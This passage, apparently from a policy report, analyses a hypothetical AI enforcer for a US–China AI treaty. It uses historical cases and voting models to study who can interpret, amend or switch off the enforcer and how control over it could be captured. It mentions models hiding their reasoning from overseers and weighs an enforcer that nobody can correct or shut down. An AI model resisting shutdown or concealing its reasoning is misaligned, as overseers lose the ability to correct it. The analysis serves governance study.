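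The UN did eventually send soldiers abroad. The Charter's drafters had expected the great powers to supply them, but smaller countries did so instead, as the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield noted in his *Foreword* (1963) to a special issue of *International Organization*. UN troops patrolled between Egypt and Israel after the Suez crisis of 1956, and a much larger force went to the Congo in 1960 and nearly bankrupted the UN. Only the Congo force did much fighting, and none had the task of punishing a great power.

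### The debate of 1963

The special issue *International Force* (Bloomfield, 1963) brought together several scholars to consider what a stronger international force would involve. American policy since 1960 had been that disarmament required a world force that no state could challenge. Bloomfield suspected that the policy's supporters had not grasped that this meant a limited world government. They also had not settled who would command the force or where it would be based, which would affect how easily a country could seize it.

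In *The Political Conditions for an International Police Force*, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau (1963) argued that any police force must be reliable and effective. A reliable force is loyal to the political authorities and agrees with them about law and justice. An effective force is also strong enough to deal with the people likely to break the law. A force cannot be effective unless it is reliable, though a reliable force may still be too weak.

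Morgenthau drew on histories of the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of German states that lasted until 1806. After Frederick the Great of Prussia, a powerful member, invaded Saxony in 1756, the Empire raised a joint army to punish him. The army was unreliable. It consisted of small contingents from many states, and some of its Protestant soldiers sympathised with Frederick. In November 1757, he routed it and its French allies at Rossbach with about half as many men.

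An AI enforcer might do better on both counts, since it would have no home state and could be much stronger than any signatory. But Morgenthau's test of reliability assumes that a police force answers to authorities who share an idea of justice. The United States and China do not, so even an enforcer loyal to the text they signed could seem disloyal to one of them whenever the text was unclear.

The psychiatrist Henry Dicks (1963) wrote in *National Loyalty, Identity, and the International Soldier* that no group can pursue its aims effectively if its members are torn between loyalties. He considered how an international force might prevent such conflicts in its ranks. He suggested the Gurkhas, Nepalese soldiers who serve in foreign armies, and the French Foreign Legion as possible models.

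*Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), part of a study for the American disarmament agency, disputes the second model, the French Foreign Legion. All the Legion's senior officers were French, and its foreign recruits usually expected to become French citizens. The Legion showed that men of many nationalities could serve one state, but it was no evidence that they would serve a body above all states. Even their service to France was not always faithful, and in 1961 the French government disbanded the Legion's parachute battalions because they seemed likely to mutiny.

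Grenville Clark and the lawyer Louis Sohn tried to solve the loyalty problem with quotas. In their plan for world peace, no country could supply more than 3% of the force, so a majority of its members would have to come from at least 17 countries, compared with 3 under Stassen's rule. Nobody from the 12 most populous countries could serve in the top command, and the force could have no bases on their territory. Sohn suggested putting them on islands such as Malta, Iceland and Cyprus.

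The 1965 article objects that these rules would move military power from the countries that had it to countries with little experience of using it. It also rejects a suggestion that states should keep their arms factories and run them for the world force, because any state could then cripple the force by withholding supplies. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, by contrast, suggests that an enforcer is harder to misuse if it needs supplies from both states. Both points are right, so a treaty between the United States and China would have to choose between an enforcer that either state could disable by withholding supplies and one that whoever seized it could run alone.

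Schelling instead suggested stationing the force inside the large industrial countries, which the 1965 article describes as much more practical than using the islands. The force would be close to the states it was most likely to have to fight, but those states could surround its bases.

According to the article, Schelling also argued that any force that was more than ceremonial would need a strategy, and that choosing the strategy would become a central issue in world politics because it would do so much to shape them. The states could therefore start competing for control of a force before it existed, by trying to write its plans. With an AI enforcer, they would compete over its mandate and training data.

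In his 1963 essay, Schelling noted that NATO could not openly plan for certain contingencies because its members found them too sensitive to discuss. An international force would have this problem more severely, since its most important plans would be for war against its own sponsors. An AI enforcer could prepare such plans without officers who might leak them, but sponsors who never saw the plans could not check them for bias.

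Schelling left open how a distrustful political authority would divide the command. He mentioned the Roman generals who commanded on alternate days during Hannibal's invasion. The arrangement made it harder for either to become too powerful, but Roman historians blamed it for the disaster at Cannae in 216 BC, when the more reckless general led the army into battle on his day in command.

In *Erewhon or Lilliput?* (1963), the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann agreed that great powers needed arms control, but thought they would not spell out and apply the necessary measures until the Cold War was already ending. He also saw an advantage in informal restraint. He compared breaking a formal law to smashing a plate-glass window, which makes a noise and brings the police, and breaching informal restraint to throwing a stone across an open field, which attracts less attention.

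He was too pessimistic about arms limits, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed explicit ones in 1972. He was right about a joint force, which they never seriously tried to build, even after the Cold War ended. His window also illustrates a danger of automatic enforcement. Rival governments sometimes keep the peace by overlooking small violations, and an AI enforcer would have to be able to overlook some too.

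### Cyprus, 1974

Cyprus, one of Sohn's proposed island bases, already had three guarantor states. It became independent from Britain in 1960 with a constitution that divided power between its Greek majority and Turkish minority. Under the Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey promised to protect the island's independence and the main parts of that constitution. If someone broke the treaty, the guarantors had to consult one another. If they could not act together, each could act alone, but only to restore the arrangements the treaty had established.

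This rule ensured that no guarantor could veto enforcement. On 15 July 1974, Greek officers acting for the military government in Athens overthrew the Cypriot president, Archbishop Makarios, so one of the guarantors had broken the arrangement it was supposed to protect. Turkey asked Britain to intervene jointly, Britain declined, and Turkey invaded alone on 20 July. Within days, both the new regime in Cyprus and the military government in Athens had collapsed, and a constitutional successor to Makarios took office. In August, Turkish forces advanced again until they held more than a third of the island, and Turkish troops are still there.

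Cyprus's guarantors deadlocked, and Turkey then used the right to enforce the treaty for its own purposes. Lawyers still dispute whether the clause allowed force. MIRI's draft treaty contains a similar right, which would let any signatory with credible evidence attack a rival's AI project. The draft would have each signatory announce what would make it stop attacking, but Turkey's aims were also limited on paper.

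A jointly controlled AI system with enough force could have reversed the coup with no territorial aims of its own, but it would then have had to decide what to restore. Greek and Turkish Cypriots had stopped sharing power after fighting broke out in December 1963, and each side blamed the other. Following the treaty literally would have required the system to impose a constitution that had not worked for ten years.

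### Weapons with two keys

NATO began sharing nuclear weapons in the late 1950s. Britain took 60 American Thor missiles, and crews could launch one only if a British officer and an American officer each turned a key. Elsewhere in Europe, allies owned the aircraft or missiles while American soldiers kept the warheads. American custody was sometimes weak. Members of Congress who toured the bases in 1960 saw allied fighter-bombers loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a single American sentry. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for the weapons in Europe that opened only with a code from the American side.

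The locks let the allies block a launch but not fire alone. The United States has kept bombs in several allied countries on similar terms ever since, and no ally is known to have tried to take one. But during the Cyprus crisis of 1974, Greece and Turkey came close to war while both had American warheads on their soil, and the United States moved some of the warheads out of reach of Greek and Turkish forces. After a failed coup in Turkey in 2016, the authorities cut off outside power to the Incirlik air base, where analysts believe the United States stores bombs, and arrested the base's Turkish commander.

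Two keys work for allies because they have the same enemy and because deadlock is usually the safer outcome, since the weapons stay where they are. Between rivals, one key-holder would be the target and would never turn its key. An AI enforcer with orders agreed in advance would avoid this problem, but only by giving up the second key, which has made the NATO system safe.

In the early 1960s, the United States proposed that its allies share a fleet of 25 ships carrying 200 nuclear missiles, with a crew from several countries on each ship. The navy tried a mixed crew on one destroyer for about a year and a half, and the sailors worked together well enough. But the United States would have kept a veto over firing the missiles, France refused to take part, and Britain was unenthusiastic. President Johnson let the proposal lapse. Dicks's problem of divided loyalty turned out to be manageable,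 but the fleet failed because governments did not want to join, which replacing the sailors with AI would not have changed.

### The American federation and 1861

The American states did give a common government power over themselves. Under their first constitution, Congress could ask them for money and soldiers but could not make them provide either. When delegates met in Philadelphia in 1787 to design a stronger government, they considered letting it use force against a disobedient state. James Madison argued that this would look more like war than punishment, and that the state would regard the union as dissolved. The delegates instead let the government tax and prosecute individuals directly. Rhode Island boycotted the convention and ratified the new constitution only in 1790, after the Senate had voted to cut off its trade. The other twelve states could put that kind of pressure on Rhode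 Island because it was small, but nobody could do the same to China or the United States.

Urey's policeman with a sidearm enforces the law against individuals, much as the American government does. A joint enforcer could do the same by acting against the people who ran an illegal data centre, not against the whole country. It would need permission to operate inside both countries, and it would work only while their governments did not interfere. Hoffmann cites the scholar Inis Claude's point that a world government facing a rebel group would be less like a state facing a troublemaker than a state facing a minority. The United States faced such a minority in 1861, when the Civil War began.

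For decades, Congress tried to keep the numbers of slave and free states about equal so that neither group could control the Senate. That balance ended in 1850, and the free states' population was growing faster. In November 1860, Abraham Lincoln won the presidency without carrying a single slave state. He promised to leave slavery alone where it existed and accepted a constitutional amendment that would have made the promise permanent. Seven states still seceded before he took office, and four more followed. Many of their leaders feared what a growing northern majority would later do with the federal government, whatever Lincoln promised. They were in the position of Fearon's declining state, fighting over a common enforcer that their rivals had won in an election.

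The federal army had only about 16,000 soldiers, most of them on the western frontier. The seceding states seized most of the federal forts and arsenals on their territory, often without a fight, and the general in Texas surrendered his whole command. Roughly a quarter of the army's officers joined the South, though nearly all the ordinary soldiers stayed. The war killed more than 600,000 people before the Union was restored. The federation therefore suffered from capture in two ways. The South feared that the North had lawfully captured the government, and then seized whatever parts of the government's forces it could reach.

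AI commanders with no home state would not have defected, but the arsenals would still have been in the South. The southern states might also have stayed in the Union if no election could have changed the enforcer's mandate, since they would have had less to fear from losing an election. But that mandate would have included protecting slavery, and an enforcer that nobody could alter would have prevented the United States from abolishing it by constitutional amendment in 1865.

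## Who may interpret, change or switch off the enforcer

Even if the United States and China complete the handover, the enforcer works, and nobody has tampered with it, somebody still has to interpret the treaty in unclear cases, decide when to change its terms, and decide when to switch the enforcer off. A state that controls any of these decisions can capture the enforcer without seizing its facilities or bribing its engineers.

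In the 11-year example, the rising state would gain 3 from a lawful vote to switch the enforcer off, the same as from a disabling attack, and the power to rewrite the terms would be worth as much to it as capturing the enforcer by force. A state could gain less visibly by controlling interpretation, for example by having its own new data centres ruled outside the cap and its rival's ruled inside it.

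If the signatories gave nobody the power to interpret, change or switch off the enforcer, nobody could abuse those powers, but nobody could stop an enforcer that malfunctioned or correct one that misread the treaty either.

### How many votes it should take to stop the enforcer

Suppose *n* parties have one vote each, and the enforcer stops when *m* of them vote to stop it. Up to *v* of the parties may be cheating together. The cheats might want to stop a sound enforcer to escape punishment, so their votes alone must not be enough, and *m* has to be greater than *v*. Or they might have gained control of the enforcer and want to keep it running. The honest parties must then be able to stop it without them. There may be only *n* − *v* honest parties, so *m* cannot be greater than that. Together, the two conditions are:

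*v* < *m* ≤ *n* − *v*

A whole number *m* can meet both conditions only if *n* is greater than 2*v*, so the cheats must number fewer than half the parties.

| Parties | Possible cheats | Votes to stop that make a safe rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | None |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 2 | None |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |

Two rivals on their own have no safe rule for switching off the enforcer. If one vote is enough, a state that is cheating can switch it off after its rival has given up its weapons. If both must agree, a state that has captured the enforcer can block the shutdown.

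A compromise would be to let either state pause the enforcer briefly, after which it would restart automatically. Either could then halt a strike it thought was a mistake. But the pause has to be shorter than the time a state needs to win a war while the enforcer is off. If AI makes it possible to win in a few hours, a safe pause may be too short for engineers to find out what went wrong.

The rule also assumes that every honest party turns up and votes correctly. If one honest party might be absent, the signatories need four parties to guard against one cheat, with two votes enough to stop the enforcer. If the cheat might fool an honest party into voting with it, the signatories need five parties and three votes, the same as for two cheats.

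The signatories can require several parties to agree without trusting a clerk to count the votes. Adi Shamir's *How to share a secret* (1979) describes a way to split data, such as a shutdown code, into pieces so that any *k* of them rebuild it and *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it. If five parties hold one piece each and three pieces rebuild the code, a thief who steals two pieces learns nothing about it, and the parties can still rebuild it if a fire destroys two. Once they have rebuilt the code, though, anyone who sees it can copy it. That hardly matters for a code that they use once to shut the system down, but a code for changing the rules could be used again, so each party should approve changes with its own signature.

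### The price of a neutral vote

The United States and China would therefore need at least one trusted third party. Dai found that no such party exists when only two blocs are left. The third party would have the deciding vote whenever the two countries disagreed, so both would have reason to bribe or threaten it.

In the 11-year example, the rising state would pay up to 3 for a neutral's vote to switch the enforcer off. Its rival would lose 3 if the enforcer were switched off, so it could match the offer. A vote that handed over control of the enforcer would be worth up to 5. Adding neutrals makes each vote worth less to a briber. With five parties, the rising state needs two of the three neutrals, so it can offer each of them only half as much.

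But the rising state can get around this by promising each of the three neutrals a large payment for a decisive vote to stop the enforcer, and a token payment for a vote to stop it that isn't decisive. A neutral that expects to be decisive will take the large payment. One that doesn't might as well take the token payment, since its vote changes nothing. So all three vote to stop the enforcer, no single vote is decisive, and the rising state makes only three token payments.

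A secret ballot would make this scheme much harder, because the rising state could not tell whom to pay. The neutrals also have good reason to doubt that a state about to escape its enforcer will keep its promises. Neither obstacle does much to prevent threats. A great power can threaten to punish all the neutrals if the vote goes against it, without knowing how any of them voted, and each neutral has to consider what that power could do to it once the enforcer is off.

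Adding members also achieves nothing if every party votes with one of two blocs. Suppose two of five parties always vote with the United States and one always votes with China, so one bloc has three votes and the other has two. The first bloc can stop the enforcer whenever it likes. Since *v* is now the size of the largest bloc, a safe rule exists only if no bloc has half the votes or more. With two blocs, one always has at least half, so no safe rule exists, just as with only two members.

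The 1953 Korean armistice set up a commission of four neutral nations to check that neither side brought in new weapons. The United Nations side chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The members disagreed about what they saw, and the inspections at ports in the South and North ended in 1956. A treaty between the United States and China would need neutrals that both sides accepted, which is harder than letting each side nominate its own.

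### How an AI would read an unclear clause

A state might train two AI systems just under a treaty's cap and then combine them, leaving it unclear whether it has broken the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* considers how an AI agent could settle such questions using the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). The United States has never ratified the convention, but its State Department has said that the convention codifies customary law.

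The AI would start with the ordinary meaning of the words in their context, including the treaty's annexes. Read that way, two training runs under the cap are both legal. But the convention requires an interpreter to consider the treaty's purpose too. If the preamble says that the parties want to prevent systems above a certain ability, a combined system above that level would defeat the aim, and interpreters prefer a reading under which the treaty works. The AI would then look at how the parties had applied the clause. If the United States had combined systems twice and China had not objected, that would count in favour of allowing it. The AI would also consider other international law that binds both states. If the meaning was still obscure or the result absurd, it could consult the records of the negotiations.

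Two good lawyers may disagree because these considerations can support different readings. The convention doesn't specify who may interpret a treaty, so it doesn't exclude an AI. In the proposal, however, an agent's reading governs only what that agent does, and its owner can still argue for a different one, whereas a joint enforcer's reading would determine whose data centre it destroyed.

A state could try to influence that reading from outside by inventing evidence of how the parties had applied the treaty. The proposal cites a network called Pravda, which published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. The signatories could prevent this by letting the enforcer consult only records that both had authenticated. They could also have it treat its own past rulings as the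 main evidence of what the treaty means. That would make its rulings more predictable, but later rulings would follow any early mistake.

The convention allows parties to give their terms special meanings, so the signatories could define "training run" to include systems that somebody later combines. The treaty could settle thousands of such cases in advance, because an AI can work with a much longer text than diplomats usually write. But the treaty would probably exist in English and Chinese, and a longer text gives the two versions more chances to differ.

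A joint enforcer could also be biased while staying within the bounds of reasonable argument. A government's lawyers look for a defensible reading that suits their client, while a judge is supposed to look for the best one. States might want their own agents to behave like the lawyers, but a joint enforcer would have to behave like the judge. It would be hard to tell whether it did, because an AI model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, and training a model not to express bad reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning. A false step in a long calculation usually leads to a wrong answer that somebody can spot, but a false premise in a legal argument may only make the preferred answer easier to reach.

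The signatories could judge the enforcer by its rulings instead of inspecting its reasoning, testing it on invented disputes until both accepted the results. People assess human judges in much the same way, since nobody can read a judge's mind. But the two governments would have to agree on the right answers to the test cases, including those in which one of them was the offender.

### Who corrects a wrong ruling

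If both governments think the enforcer has misread the treaty, they can agree on a new interpretation and tell the enforcer to follow it. If only one thinks so, they need a judge, and *Treaty-Following AI* favours a human tribunal whose decisions the AI systems would have to follow. The tribunal could also rule on hypothetical disputes, so that the enforcer had case law to work from before a real dispute arose.

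Another possible judge is the stored original of the AI. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) proposes reloading it to check later versions for drift, and compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. But if the original had misunderstood the treaty, it would repeat the mistake.

States can disable a tribunal as well as an enforcer. The members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) formally kept the power to interpret its founding agreement, but its judges gradually took over much of that work. The United States objected to how the judges used this power and blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body had too few members to hear appeals. If the United States and China each chose one judge, they would need a third to decide every case on which the other two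 split. That judge would be worth bribing for the same reasons as a neutral state.

A tribunal is also slow. The enforcer could start with reversible measures, such as cutting power to a disputed data centre, and wait for a ruling before destroying anything. That would limit the damage from a mistake, but it wouldn't work against a breach that gave the cheat a decisive advantage within days.

*Treaty-Following AI* points out that a tribunal's rulings might drift too far from what the states intended, in which case the states could withdraw and write another treaty. A joint enforcer strong enough to make states comply with the treaty would remove that check on the tribunal, unless the treaty allowed states to leave.

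### Who may change the rules

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a different kind of joint system, in which AI chips refuse any computation forbidden by an international ruleset. In the basic design, a few major states or blocs must all sign each new version of the rules. Each version expires after a set time, perhaps three months, and chips without a current version lock down. If the states can't agree on a new version, a majority can extend the old one.

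Requiring everyone's signature prevents one group from using the rules against another. Under majority voting, the other states could slow down a type of chip used mainly by one state, or force a leading state to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto, as the Soviet Union did over the Baruch Plan. A state might accept majority rule if it could not predict whether it would be in the minority, but the United States and China probably could predict this.

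The veto becomes dangerous when the rules need repair. A state that found a flaw letting its own chips ignore the rules could refuse to sign the update that would fix it, and would then be the only state the rules did not bind. If its signature were also needed to extend the old version, it could refuse that too and let the other states' chips lock down while its own kept working. If one signature were enough to extend the old version, a state could agree to stricter rules and secretly renew the old ones for some of its data centres.

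Expiry dates don't remove the need for a third party. Suppose an enforcer shuts down unless *r* parties vote to renew it. The honest parties must be able to renew it without the cheats' votes, so *r* can be at most *n* − *v*. The cheats must not be able to renew a captured enforcer on their own, so *r* must be greater than *v*. These are the same conditions as for a vote to stop, and two rivals still cannot meet them.

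The number of votes required can depend on the kind of change. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), chips could require different numbers of signatures for different updates. A joint enforcer might need a majority of five parties for security repairs, but the consent of both great powers for any change to the cap. Somebody would have to decide which changes count as repairs, because a state that secured three votes could present a change that benefits itself as a bug fix.

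An update could also change how the chips accept later updates, which would be the most valuable change for a state to control. If three of five votes can alter the voting rule, three states acting together once can permanently give themselves all the votes. The signatories could make some rules, including the voting rule, impossible to change, but then they could not repair a security flaw in those rules.

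### Whether an enforcer that nobody can capture would be worse

If the treaty is unjust, an enforcer that nobody can capture would make the injustice permanent. Preventing capture, which this report has so far treated as the goal, therefore carries its own risk.

If the American and Chinese governments had built an enforcer in 1980 that no one could change, it would have held China to terms that reflected its economy at the time, which was a small fraction of the size of America's. Countries that did not sign would have been worse off, since neither signatory would have had to offer them anything.

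The treaty would also preserve the moral views of the leaders who approved it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that moral progress may depend partly on new generations replacing old ones, as the physicist Max Planck thought scientific progress did. An AI enforcer need never die or retire, so it would still apply those leaders' views even if people came to find the treaty's terms abhorrent.

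Those leaders might not even represent their own people. Two autocrats could agree to protect each other's governments, and the enforcer would then treat a revolution as a breach. Austria, Prussia and Russia similarly agreed at Troppau in 1820 to act against revolutions, and the next year an Austrian army overthrew the new constitutional government in Naples. Human soldiers can refuse to fight or turn on their rulers. A government that replaced them with loyal AI systems would no longer face that danger, as Forethought observes in *AGI and Lock-in*.

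So a tyrant has reason to want a perfect enforcer, and the tyrant's subjects might be better off with one that could fail. Whether a fallible enforcer is better in general depends on when it fails. In this invented example, the terms have an 80% chance of being good, which gives the world a value of 1 a year, and a 20% chance of being bad, which gives it −3 a year. Without an enforcer, the value is 0. The table gives the average result over 100 years.

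| What happens to the enforcer | Average value over 100 years |
|---|---|
| It lasts, whatever its terms | 20 |
| It fails after 50 years, whatever its terms | 10 |
| It fails after 50 years if the terms are good, after 10 if they are bad | 34 |
| It lasts, and the parties replace bad terms with good ones after 10 years | 92 |

An enforcer that can fail is better than a permanent one here only if it fails sooner when its terms are bad. That seems doubtful, because the people a treaty harms most rarely have the means to capture a superhuman army. A rival government or an ambitious general is more likely to succeed, but has little reason to set better terms. Failure could also lead to war. If each collapse lowered the value by 20, the third row would drop from 34 to 14, below the value of the permanent enforcer.

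If the chance of bad terms in this example were 30% instead of 20%, a permanent enforcer would be worth −20, and the world would be better off without it. If two governments wrote a treaty in a hurry during an arms race, it could easily be that risky.

### The case for permanence, and some middle courses

Some rules might be worth keeping forever. Nearly everyone would want a lasting ban on weapons that could end civilisation. Forethought argues in *AGI and Lock-in* that some stability may even be necessary to stop others from locking in worse values. It prefers an institution that resists all change except from a few sources its makers endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

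The declining state has a more immediate reason to want permanence. In the 11-year example, the deal is worth 6 to it, including 0.5 from the last year. If the enforcer expired one year early, the rising state could take all of the last year's yield, because the declining state would lose more in a war over it than it could win. That would leave the declining state with 5.5, slightly less than the 5.6 it can expect from fighting at once, so even a short gap at the end can ruin the deal.

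The declining state may accept an enforcer that expires early if it gets a large enough share of the yield before then. Suppose the enforcer lasts only until the end of year six. The declining state can then count on just 0.5 from the last five years, but it would still sign if it got at least 82% of each year's yield in years two to six. The rising state would receive 5.4 in total, compared with the 3.4 it could expect from war. An expiry date is also easier to accept if the rivals expect to be less dangerous to each other by then, but they can't know this when they sign.

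A right to leave after a period of notice would give a trapped state a way out. During that period, the enforcer could reverse the handover by returning weapons to both sides in small equal steps. In the ten-step example, it would become weaker than a cheating state once it had returned seven of the ten instalments, and the two states would have to deter each other again. A state that had fallen behind in every other kind of power during the treaty might not survive long after that. The right to leave is therefore more useful to the stronger state, which also has more reason to break the deal.

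Requiring both great powers to consent to amendments is safer. Neither could use an amendment to take from the other, and while the enforcer works, neither could back its demands with a threat of war. The two could still fix mistakes that hurt them both. But a state favored by the current terms would have no reason to accept a fairer division, and countries outside the treaty would have no vote.

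A narrow mandate would help those people more. An enforcer that only kept the peace and blocked rival systems, as in the night-watchman essay, would leave each country free to change its laws or overthrow its rulers. The mandate could not stay very narrow, since stopping rival systems means watching advanced AI research everywhere. Aarne and Petrie consider a ratchet that would let the rules become looser but never stricter. This would protect people from an enforcer that gradually took on more duties, but it suits AI badly because a cap on training has to tighten as training methods improve.

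Any amendment rule has to identify which government may vote for each country. After the Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, the defeated government in Taipei kept China's seat at the United Nations, with its veto in the Security Council, until the member states voted in 1971 to give the seat to Beijing. A joint enforcer would need its own test for who speaks for China or the United States after a coup, a civil war or a disputed election. If it recognised whoever held the signing keys, a general who seized them would also gain his country's vote over the enforcer. Recognising only the government that signed the original agreement would avoid this, but the enforcer could then go on taking orders from that government after it had lost power.
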